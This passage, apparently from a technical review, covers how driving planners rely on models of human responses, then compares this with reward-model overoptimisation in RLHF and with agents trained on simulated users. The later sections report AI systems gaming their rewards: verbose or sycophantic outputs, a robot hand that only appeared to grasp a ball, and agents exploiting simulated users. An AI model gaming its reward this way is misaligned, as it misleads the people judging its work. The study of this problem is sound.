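Leung and colleagues tested the controller on a full-size research car at about 8 m/s. The car swapped lanes with a virtual car that a person drove with a joystick, sometimes swerving carelessly into the real car's path. They compared their controller with one that only followed the planned path and one that switched to the strongest evasive manoeuvre whenever V ran low, braking hard and swerving sharply. Theirs was almost as safe as the switching controller and almost as smooth as the path follower. In a simulation where the other car curved into its lane, a controller that assumed that car would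 hold its speed and heading collided with it, but theirs avoided the collision. They also ran the research car at about 4 m/s against a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car.

The guarantee didn't strictly hold, though. V dipped below zero in the tests, which should be impossible if the calculation is right. Leung and colleagues had assumed that the car could change its steering instantly, but moving it from one limit to the other takes about two seconds. V could therefore drop from 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. The method still depended on a model of the car, even though it no longer needed one of the driver.

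Intervening earlier would not have solved this. A buffer above 0.5 might have given the steering enough time, but V was already about 0.5 when the two cars started side by side, so the controller would have blocked the lane swap even with a careful driver in the other car. At a buffer of just 0.05, a driver who stayed in their own lane but slightly off-centre could already make the car swerve.

### Everything the model rates as likely enough

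A planner can use its human model to leave out the most improbable responses without relying on exact probabilities. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, keep every action u_H whose probability reaches a threshold δ:

U(z) = {u_H : P(u_H | z) ≥ δ}

Here z combines the person's position with the planner's current beliefs about them, such as where they are heading. The software treats all the remaining actions as equally possible and calculates the region the person could reach by taking them, updating its beliefs along each possible path. This region is very wide when δ is close to zero, and raising δ brings it closer to an ordinary forecast.

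The junction example shows why this helps. The model predicts a 97% chance of a yield when the true figure is 60%, so a planner that relies on the percentage pulls out. With δ at 1%, the model only has to be right that a failure to yield is more than 1% likely. It puts the chance at 3%, so the car waits. With δ at 5%, the planner would discard the failure to yield and pull out.

Bansal and colleagues guarantee that the predicted region contains every place the real person can reach through actions that person is at least δ-likely to take, provided those actions are also at least δ-likely under the planner's beliefs. This condition is much weaker than requiring accurate probabilities, but a model can fail it by rating a common response as almost impossible.

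The threshold also applies to each step separately. Suppose the discarded actions have a combined probability of 4% at every step, and steps are independent. Over 20 steps, there is a 56% chance that the person takes at least one discarded action, although a single such action may not carry them outside the predicted region. The region can also include paths that hardly anybody would take, because each path can be a long series of actions that are only moderately unlikely. The robot has to avoid those paths too.

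In a simulated test, the robot's model assumed that a person was walking to one of two goals, but the person walked straight between them. When the robot used an ordinary probabilistic forecast, it collided with the person because the forecast gave too little probability to the middle path. When it used the set of reasonably likely actions instead, it went around the person safely because that set included walking straight ahead. Bansal and colleagues demonstrated the same behaviour with a small wheeled robot and a real pedestrian.

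They also used reachability to calculate how long a robot might need to guard against two kinds of person, one who walks almost straight and one who moves at random. The robot starts out 90% sure that the person is the random kind. If the person actually walks almost straight, the robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure of that. It takes longest when the person keeps veering by about 15 degrees, which fits both descriptions, and a merge would usually be over by then.

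Villaflor and colleagues' max-min search also plans for the worst response, but only among the few that its network has learned.

### Plans that keep a way out

A fixed plan has to suit every response in the set, while a plan with branches can answer each response differently. Contingency planning uses such plans. At the junction, the best fixed plan is to wait, which scores 0. If the car could find out whether the driver will yield before committing itself, it would go in 60% of encounters and average 0.6 points. In general,

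Σ_h P(h) max_u R(u, h) ≥ max_u Σ_h P(h) R(u, h)

where the left-hand side is the average score if the car can choose after seeing the response, and the right-hand side is the score of the best fixed plan.

Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021), in *Contingencies from Observations*, apply this to a left turn across oncoming traffic, where the other driver may or may not yield. The best fixed plan is to wait outside the junction until the other car has passed, while the best contingent plan is to enter the junction, watch the other driver, and then either turn or wait. Entering the junction probes the other driver, as in the previous section, but the planner also checks in advance that it has an acceptable move if the driver keeps going.

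Their planner uses a neural network that forecasts each vehicle's next position x_t as

x_t = μ_t + σ_t z_t

where μ_t is the typical next position and σ_t is the spread around it. Both depend on what every vehicle has done so far. For other drivers, the software draws the number z_t at random. For its own car, the planner chooses the z_t values in advance. A single choice can still produce different paths, because μ_t changes once the other driver yields or fails to yield. The planner looks for the values that do best on average over many random draws for the other drivers.

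Rhinehart and colleagues compared this with two simpler planners. One chose a single fixed path and assumed that other drivers wouldn't react to it. The other chose the other driver's movements as well as its own, as if it controlled both cars, which is an extreme form of optimism bias. They tested the planners in the CARLA driving simulator on left turns, overtaking and right turns, with 30 runs of each. The last column of the table shows the number of runs in which the car finished as quickly as an expert would and had no near-collision.

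| Planner | Reached the goal | Matched an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent plan | 83 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Fixed path, no reaction expected | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Chooses the other driver's movements too | 82 of 90 | 30 of 90 |

The planner that chose both cars' movements had a near-collision every time the other driver failed to yield. The fixed-path planner always reached the goal but was never as quick as an expert. The contingent planner was nearly always quick and safe, though it failed to reach the goal in seven runs.

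The conditions suited the contingent planner. Rhinehart and colleagues generated the training data with scripted drivers, and sometimes the car kept going even though the other driver had not yielded. The network could therefore learn what happens next in such cases, which ordinary recordings rarely show. The other driver also had a clear choice between yielding and not yielding.

A contingent plan helps less against a response to which the model gives a very low probability. If the model puts the chance of a failure to yield at 3%, only about three in a hundred of its random draws will include one, and the planner may give too little weight to being able to stop. Contingent planning also doesn't guarantee that the car can stop in time, whereas Leung and colleagues' controller checks this. A planner could use both methods, with branches for the expected responses and an escape manoeuvre for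 the rest.

### Staying where the model is reliable

Instead of widening the set of responses, a planner can restrict itself to plans for which the forecast is probably right. A common way to find these plans is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points, and to treat disagreement between them as a warning. Such a group of models is an ensemble. The planner scores each plan by

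average score − λ × (spread of the scores)

Suppose five models score an abrupt merge at 9, 5, 3, 1 and −3. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 4. With λ = 1, subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives the merge a score of −1, so the car waits. This penalty works when the models have little data about a manoeuvre and fill the gap with different predictions. It doesn't correct an error that all the models have learned. Five models trained on the junction recordings would all predict a yield 97% of the time, and their agreement would make pulling out look well supported.

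A trust region limits how far the search can move from a plan for which the planner has a forecast. Distelzweig and colleagues use one in INTERACT. The planner first creates five anchor plans, which are rough manoeuvres such as an early lane change or staying in lane at a lower speed. The forecasting network SMART then predicts how other vehicles would react to each anchor over the next few seconds. Finally, the planner refines each anchor by maximising

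J_i(u) = S(path of u, Ŷ_i) − λ · (1/T) Σ_t ‖p_t(u) − p_t(anchor i)‖

where u is a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, S scores the resulting path against the forecast Ŷ_i, and p_t is the car's position at step t. The last term is the average distance from the anchor. The search tests 24 candidates in each of 10 rounds, so five forecasts serve 1,200 candidate plans.

Distelzweig and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that other drivers react more to what the car appears to be trying to do than to its exact path, so a forecast for one lane change also holds for similar lane changes nearby.

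Their tests of λ are some of the best evidence that a driving planner can exploit its forecasts. When they removed the penalty but kept the same forecasting network, the progress score on Test14-hard, the harder nuPlan set, rose by 4.0 points compared with the usual λ of 0.1. However, the share of scenarios with a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points on that set and by 6.7 points on lane changes in interPlan. Raising λ to 0.5 lowered the progress score on the harder set by 2.5 points without making the car any safer.

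We would expect this if a freer search finds plans that are safe only according to the forecast. But Distelzweig and colleagues don't report the planner's predicted time to collision for those plans, so it may instead have chosen plans with smaller predicted margins because they made more progress. The lane-change result is also a difference of only two scenarios out of 30. The harder set provides firmer evidence, since its 6.3-point difference is about 17 scenarios.

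INTERACT had the best overall score on four of the seven test sets, came second on two and third on one. It scored 85.3 on the harder nuPlan set, compared with 75.2 for PDM-Closed, and 89.1 on the lane changes, compared with 84.5 for the best earlier planner. The lane-change score may overstate its ability. The scores listed there for PDM-Closed, PlanTF and DTPP match the averages of their IDM scores in the tests by Hagedorn and colleagues, so the simulated drivers were probably IDM drivers, who brake for any car that gets in front of them.

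The penalty can't correct a forecast that is wrong at the anchor. If SMART wrongly predicts that another driver will yield when the car follows an anchor that pulls out, a plan that follows the anchor exactly incurs no penalty. The planner also makes its final choice among the five refined plans using the score S without the penalty, which favours the anchor with the most optimistic forecast. On the harder set, using more than five anchors led to more collisions that were the car's fault. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to riskier manoeuvres among the extra anchors, but each extra anchor also gives the planner another chance to find an overly favourable forecast.

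They also set λ to zero for any anchor whose forecast predicts a collision. This makes sense because the car has to get away from such an anchor, but it also lets the search move furthest from the anchor in dangerous situations, where the forecast matters most.

### Regions with a measured error rate

Conformal prediction, which the previous section mentioned briefly, sets the size of C from the model's past errors. Suppose a developer has 99 recorded encounters that the model did not train on. For each one, the developer measures the largest distance between the predicted path and the real one, then sorts the 99 distances and takes the 90th smallest as a radius. If the next encounter is of the same kind, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 90% chance that it falls within the radius. With n encounters and a permitted error rate α, the developer takes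 the distance with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The planner then stays at least that radius plus a safety distance away from the predicted path.

This method works for any model, because a bad one gets a larger radius. But the 90% is an average over all encounters, and the misses may be concentrated in the few where the car cuts in. A rate suitable for driving also requires a lot of data. A region that holds 99.99% of the time needs at least 9,999 encounters, because k can be no larger than n.

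The guarantee fails if using the regions changes how people behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* gives the example of a pedestrian who walks almost as predicted while the car keeps its distance. If the developer then reduces the region's radius, the car passes closer, the pedestrian reacts, and the prediction errors exceed the new radius.

The paper's solution is to add a margin for the change in the car's behaviour. Let q_j be the radius measured with the current plan π_j. The radius for the next plan has to satisfy

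r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + β ‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖

where β limits how far people's paths can shift for a given change in the car's commands. The new plan itself depends on the new radius. If κ limits how strongly a change in radius feeds back into people's movements, and the measured radius is below the current one, a safe update is

r_{j+1} = (q_j + κ r_j) / (1 + κ)

If the current radius is 2 metres, the measured radius is 1 metre and κ is 0.5, the next radius is 1.33 metres. The car gets closer in small steps, with new measurements after each one.

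In a simulation with 1,000 runs per step, this method's predicted region contained the pedestrian at the required rate of 90% while its radius shrank to about 0.78 metres. When the planner used each measured radius without the margin, the rate fell to nearly zero in the early steps and recovered later. With a single calibration at the start, the rate stayed near zero. The simulated pedestrian moves away from the car, so leaving the predicted region doesn't necessarily put them in danger. In a second simulation with six quadcopters, none of the methods caused collisions.

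The method's weak point is β, which nobody knows for human drivers. The method assumes that a small change in the car's movement causes a proportionally small change in other people's, but yielding is often all or nothing. If edging forward another ten centimetres makes a driver brake instead of accelerate, the driver's two possible paths soon differ by many metres. β would have to be enormous to cover that difference, and the car could then hardly change its behaviour. The method also needs a starting radius that is known to be safe.

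Several related methods make different assumptions:

- *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends the same kind of margin to controllers that react continuously to the current situation.
- *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also starts from a policy known to be safe. It discusses methods that give more weight to old encounters resembling those the new policy will produce, and says that these weights are hard to calculate when situations have many variables. For a manoeuvre that the old policy never tried, there is nothing to reweight.
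- Binny's repeated recalibration gives a guarantee only for the final policy, so the policies along the way may be unsafe.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies a margin like the one for the pedestrian to teams of cooperating robots. In a simulation of robots moving in formation, the method kept the error rate within its 10% limit. A version without the margin exceeded the limit and had more collisions once the robots' behaviour changed. But a developer knows the software that cooperating robots run, which makes their reactions much easier to bound than a human driver's.

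### What caution costs

Adding responses to C can never raise the score that a plan is sure to achieve. If C′ contains everything in C and more, then

max_u min_{h in C′} R(u, h) ≤ max_u min_{h in C} R(u, h)

Guarding against a larger set of responses makes the planner less likely to rely on an overly optimistic prediction, but it leaves fewer manoeuvres that are safe against every response in the set. Binny measured both effects in 200 simulated encounters between two vehicles, with 30 seconds to reach a goal. The trip times in the table cover successful trips only.

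| Allowance for forecast errors | Collisions | No collision, but failed to arrive | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 0% | 6.10 s |
| Regions calibrated once | 0% | 9.5% | 7.64 s |
| Regions recalibrated repeatedly | 0.5% | 3% | 6.67 s |
| Recalibrated, with the predictor retrained | 1.5% | 1.5% | 6.83 s |

Calibrating the regions only once removed the collisions but made trips 25% longer and sometimes left the vehicles in a deadlock. The regions were far too wide, since the other vehicle left them only 0.3% of the time when the target allowed 15%. Recalibrating them recovered most of the lost time. The collision counts in the last three rows differ by at most three runs.

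Binny found the opposite error when simulating three vehicles that all used such regions. Regions calibrated only once were too narrow, and vehicles left them 40% of the time against a target of 10%. An outdated calibration can therefore make a car drive too cautiously or not cautiously enough, and the developer can't tell which without new data.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested how a driving planner performs when it doesn't count on other drivers reacting to it, by replacing INTERACT's forecasts with SMART forecasts that ignore the car's plan. On lane changes, the overall score fell by 4.4 points and progress by 6.1, with no change in safety. On the harder nuPlan set, the score rose by 0.1 points. Counting on reactions seems to help mainly when a car needs another driver to make room, and even then the benefit was modest.

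Whether this price is worth paying depends on how many drivers yield. At the junction, a car that always guards against a failure to yield never pulls out. If a fraction p of drivers would yield, it gives up

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 10 = 11p − 10 points per encounter

Waiting scores 0.78 points worse on average than pulling out if p is 98%, but 3.4 points better if p is 60%. Waiting loses at most 1 point per encounter, whereas pulling out can lose 10, so a developer who is unsure about p has good reason to be cautious.

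This reasoning assumes that waiting is safe, but it isn't always. In the 2022 Cruise crash, the car had braked in the middle of a left turn when the other driver hit it. In that position, every available plan may fail against some possible response. Leung and colleagues accept that absolute safety may be unrealistic on a crowded road, and suggest that the controller then treat V as a cost that includes the severity of a crash, so that if a collision can't be ruled out, the car chooses a slow or glancing one.

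## How far does the parallel with reward-model overoptimisation hold?

Developers of language models have a similar problem, and researchers have measured it more systematically than anyone has for cars. Developers want responses that people like, but asking people to judge every response would take too long. So they train a reward model, a neural network that predicts people's judgements, and then train the language model to score well on it. Reward-model overoptimisation occurs when this training goes too far and the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that too much of this training can make a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid, even when no score shows a problem.

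Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the usual procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, the language model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people choose the one they prefer. Second, the developers train a reward model R on these choices, so that for a prompt x it predicts

P(people prefer y₀ to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)))

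A response that scores one point higher should therefore win 73% of comparisons. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, which researchers call the policy, towards responses with high scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so the quantity to maximise is

R(x, y) − λ log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and starting policies give to response y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the new policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from the starting policy's responses, and its scores are less reliable for text that the starting policy would hardly ever write.

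### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring overoptimisation directly would require people to judge a huge number of responses, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model chose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices. They then optimised a language model against the score from one of these smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

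They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n responses and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Either way, the gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

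best-of-n: gain = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and b is smaller for larger reward models. To find the peak of the first curve, set its slope to zero:

a − 2b d = 0, so d = a/(2b)

The gain peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b), then falls back to zero at d = a/b. For reinforcement learning, the same steps give a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1).

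If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. Best-of-n selection has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 responses. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion responses, so in this example best-of-n selection could not in practice make the output worse than the starting policy's. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each training step starts from the policy the last step produced.

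Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The optimizer's curse can't explain the fall on its own. If the small model's score is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of score raises the expected gold reward by α, the weight between 0 and 1 that Smith and Winkler use to shrink estimates. More optimisation then raises the expected gold reward by less than it raises the score, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

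They also describe an error like the misleading forecast at the junction. Informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Likewise, a friendly driver waves before yielding, and the wave makes people pull out, but pulling out doesn't make a driver wave.

Two of their results are surprising. A language model with 6 billion parameters didn't overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty only acted like stopping training earlier, since the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this second result may depend on the training settings.

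The door experiment of Tian, Wen and Li is the closest parallel in planning to this curve. Stopping the search early would have helped there too.

### What later studies changed

The reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that it rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also plots gold reward against KL divergence, but does not fit a law to those plots.

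Gao and colleagues found that more training data helps, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the limit grows with √K. Once K exceeds the other term, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may do harm. A developer should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of M.

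By this formula, with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each reward model, they took the highest gold reward over all values of n up to 8,192. With the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log M explained 99.0% and M explained 57.1%. Only the results for the two larger models therefore favour the square root over log M. They used simulated preferences and did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

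Retraining the reward model during the process is another remedy. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if developers split the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same, the gain is

k · (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d) + b d log k

The second round adds 0.69 b d, the third 0.41 b d and the fourth 0.29 b d. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but didn't disappear, and for most methods the gains levelled off after the third round. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest round. Policies that continued from an earlier round's policy often failed to recover if it had been overoptimised, and restarting from the original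 policy was more reliable.

Many other remedies make the score more pessimistic where the reward model is unsure. Developers often train an ensemble of reward models and use their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

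pessimistic score = −c log(average of e^(−r/c))

where r runs over the ensemble's scores. A large c gives the average and a c near zero gives the lowest score. For the five scores of the abrupt merge in the previous section (9, 5, 3, 1 and −3), whose average is 3, the formula gives about 1.1 at c = 4.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalises responses whose internal features lie far from those of the starting policy's responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts the reward when the reward model is unsure or the human judgements disagree, and reports 93.6% fewer cases of exploitation in simple grid worlds. As with traffic forecasts, an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that a single reward model can also keep a systematic bias even after developers make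 it more robust.

### Matching the parts

Most parts of this procedure have a counterpart in a planner that relies on a human response model.

| Training a language model | Planning with a human response model |
|---|---|
| Reward model | Human response model, with the car's own reward |
| Reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection | Search through candidate plans |
| Gold reward | How well the plan turns out among real people |
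| KL penalty | Trust region around a plan with a forecast |
| Ensemble of reward models | Ensemble of predictors |
| New comparisons for each round | New recordings of people responding to the planner |

The parallel is closest for best-of-n selection, which is what a planner does when it scores n candidate plans and keeps the best. If the candidates are independent draws, d, the square root of the KL divergence between the selected plans and the original distribution, is 1.18 for 10 candidates and 2.43 for 1,000. When the plans are equally good and the model's errors are normally distributed, the average overestimate of the winning plan is roughly proportional to d, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only about doubles it.

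The parallel in the first row of the table is less exact. A reward model produces the score directly, whereas a response model predicts human behaviour, which the car's reward R_R then turns into a score.

Reinforcement learning also accumulates errors in a way that search does not. Over thousands of training steps, a language model can acquire a habit that the reward model overrates, and then repeat it in every conversation. A planner starts a new search at each update and has only a fraction of a second to complete it. In this respect CaRL, the driving network trained among cars controlled by a formula, is more like the language model than like a planner that searches.

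### Rare responses with enormous scores

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves on average, and this leaves a loophole for rare, extreme responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the loophole depends on the tail of the reward model's errors, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve:

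e^(tx) · P(error > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

Suppose the starting policy has a chance of 1/x² of writing a response that the reward model overrates by more than x points. A new policy behaves the same way 99% of the time, and otherwise writes a response overrated by at least 1,000 points. This raises its average score by about 10. The starting policy would write such a response once in a million times, and raising that to one in a hundred costs roughly

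0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) ≈ 0.09

in KL divergence. The policy can do better still by writing a response overrated by a million points once in 100,000 times. This also adds 10 points, for a KL divergence of about 0.0002. The average score can therefore rise without limit at almost no cost, while the responses are on average no better than before.

If the chance that a response is overrated by at least x points is e^(−x), the errors have a light tail. A response overrated by 1,000 points is then so improbable that writing it 1% of the time requires a KL divergence of about 10. This adds 10 points to the average error, and aiming for larger errors doesn't reduce the divergence needed to add them. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of a response's true quality, and that quality has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without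 limit.

Tests of two openly available reward models found little sign of heavy tails in their scores. The scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal, although one test with random text was ambiguous. The tests also included a search for text with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring text from that search 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

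But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. For instance, if making an answer longer raises its score but makes it read worse, optimisation can lower true quality even when the errors have light tails. The falling curves of Gao and colleagues show that something like this happens.

A driving planner is probably safe from the extreme version of overoptimisation, because its score has a limited range. At the junction, pulling out earns 1 point or loses 10, so no forecast can overrate it by more than 11 points. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that a bounded reward prevents the runaway case. A trust region also guards against this exploitation, but in a different way from a KL penalty. Distelzweig and colleagues' planner penalises each plan for its distance from an anchor, and using the plan only rarely doesn't reduce the penalty.

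Bounded errors can still cause serious mistakes. The 97% forecast overrated pulling out by only about 4 points on average, but that was enough to make the car pull out when it should have waited.

### Where the two problems differ

Unlike a reward model, which can be wrong about what people value, a response model can be wrong about what they will do. A better forecast can correct a false expectation that someone will yield, but it can't correct a reward R_R that gives no weight to whether people are frightened.

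The two errors also differ in how soon anyone can notice them. A driver who refuses to yield does so within seconds, so the software can check its forecast without human judgment. A reward model's mistake may never be noticed, because the person reading the response may make the same one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this kind of human error, since the gold model is correct by definition. They mention an earlier robot hand, trained on human feedback, that satisfied the people judging it by only appearing to grasp a ball.

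Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, show that two measures of success can disagree widely. They had 451 people play customers seeking help from an automated airline or shop agent in 165 tasks. A program checked whether the company's database ended in the correct state. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some customers may have been happy with a failed conversation because they couldn't see that the agent had made the wrong booking. In other cases the check was probably at fault, since later audits found errors in the benchmark.

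A driving log can record that a driver yielded, but not whether the driver thought the manoeuvre they yielded to was reasonable. To find that out, a developer would have to ask people, as with a language model.

Drivers also change their behaviour in response to the car, as the participants in Sagheb's experiments did when they learned to stop giving way. In the overoptimisation experiments, the gold model stays fixed while the policy changes, so a new round of comparisons brings the reward model closer to the gold model. But new traffic recordings may be out of date as soon as the developers change the planner, so repeated retraining could work less well for cars than it did for Wolf and colleagues. Real users of language models may also change what they want, but experiments with a fixed gold model can't show this.

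The two cases would differ most if the learned model were perfect. A language model trained on a perfect reward model would be optimising exactly what people value, so overoptimisation would end. A perfect response model would stop the car from misjudging how other drivers will react, but it could also make the car better at forcing them to give way. Suppose a threatening lunge would make 99% of drivers brake, but the car's model predicts 80%. The car scores 1 point if the other driver brakes and loses 10 if not. With the imperfect model, the lunge appears to be worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points, so the car waits. With a perfect model, it is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 points, so the car lunges.

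In Sagheb's driving experiments, too, the planner with the better model of people was better at holding them back. Improving the response model therefore makes it more important to get the planner's reward, R_R, right.

### Agents trained on simulated users

Chatbots and other language-model agents increasingly learn by talking to a simulated user, usually another language model instructed to play a customer or a person who wants help. This kind of training falls between reward-model overoptimisation and the exploitation of errors in a human response model. The simulated user is a human response model, since it predicts what a person would say next, and a separate reward measures whether the conversation went well.

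Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of such training with real people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, with 3 billion parameters, varying only the simulated user. One simulated user was an ordinary language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on real people's messages to chatbots. Two other language models scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and these scores provided the reward.

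Then 283 people used the assistants to write things such as a blog post or a personal statement. Each person talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better response at each turn.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with user model based on human data, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
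| Trained with user model based on human data, against trained with role-play user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training against the role-play user produced no improvement that people could notice, although it had looked very successful in simulation. The next table shows the judges' average scores, rescaled to 0–100, for each pairing of assistant and simulated user.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play user | Trained with user model based on human data |
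|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| User model based on human data | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second such model, trained on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-play user gained 20 points with that user, 12 with a more realistic one, and nothing measurable with people. This is closer to the optimizer's curse than to full overoptimisation as Gao and colleagues measured it. The large predicted gain didn't materialise, but people liked the assistant no less than the untrained one.

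Some of the error may also come from the judges. They still scored this assistant 12 points higher than the untrained one in conversations with the more realistic simulated user, but people liked the two about equally. Either real people differ from that simulated user too, or the judges rate assistants differently than people do. The study can't fully separate these explanations, partly because the people did only writing tasks while the simulated conversations covered many subjects.

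Using a more capable language model to role-play the user didn't significantly improve the assistant, but using a larger user model trained on human data did. Increasing that model from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate against the untrained assistant from 68.4% to 75.0% on a benchmark of tasks from real users.

Recorded conversations also avoid one problem with recorded traffic. A driver may have pulled out because someone waved, and that wave is missing from the forecasting model's input. The chatbot, however, wrote its reply from the text of the conversation, which the user model also receives. If the recording includes everything the chatbot received, the reply carries no extra information about the user, so the conditional and interventional forecasts agree. Replies unlike any in the recordings remain a problem, and Suh and colleagues warn that the user model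 has to stay realistic as the assistant changes.

Suh and colleagues also point out that earlier studies tested each assistant with the same role-play user it had trained with, so those studies can't show whether the gains carry over to other users. *LOGIGEN* (2026) has the same limitation. It trains customer-service agents by rewarding them for getting a database into the right state, and this reinforcement learning raised the success rate of its smaller agent from 53.5% to 71.8%. But the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the customer in both training and testing.

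Errors in a simulated user matter more in long conversations, because each one changes everything that follows. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove that for any policy π over H turns

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R_max Σ_i (H − i) δ_i

where J is the average total reward with real or simulated users, R_max is the largest possible reward per turn, and i runs from 0 to H − 1. The error δ_i measures how much the simulated user's behaviour differs from a real person's at turn i. If this error is the same at every turn, going from 5 turns to 10 multiplies the limit by 3.7. The results of Suh and colleagues fit this pattern, since the advantage of training on the more realistic user grew as conversations with that user went on.

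The same inequality would apply to a simulated driver. But δ_i depends on the policy, because it measures the error in the situations the policy brings about. A developer who measures a small error before training can't rely on it afterwards, since training may lead the policy to situations where the simulated person is least accurate. Wang and colleagues found that role-play users tend to accept wrong answers or give away the right one, and that agents learn to exploit this.

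Other studies measure how much easier simulated users are to deal with than people, without training an agent on them. Zhou and colleagues had the same agent talk to people and to 31 simulated users about the same tasks. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who were more polite and gave more information upfront. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The agent succeeded less often with four models built specifically to imitate users than it did with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following the instructions for the role. When they told another model how real customers behave, it resembled people less overall.

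Errors in simulated users don't always favour the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Changing the language model that played the user shifted the success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

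*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. A newer agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations with three leading language models as users, and in 63.6% of conversations with people. Zhou and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with people using an older agent. If both papers use the same human data, part of the gap comes from the newer agent being better than the older one.

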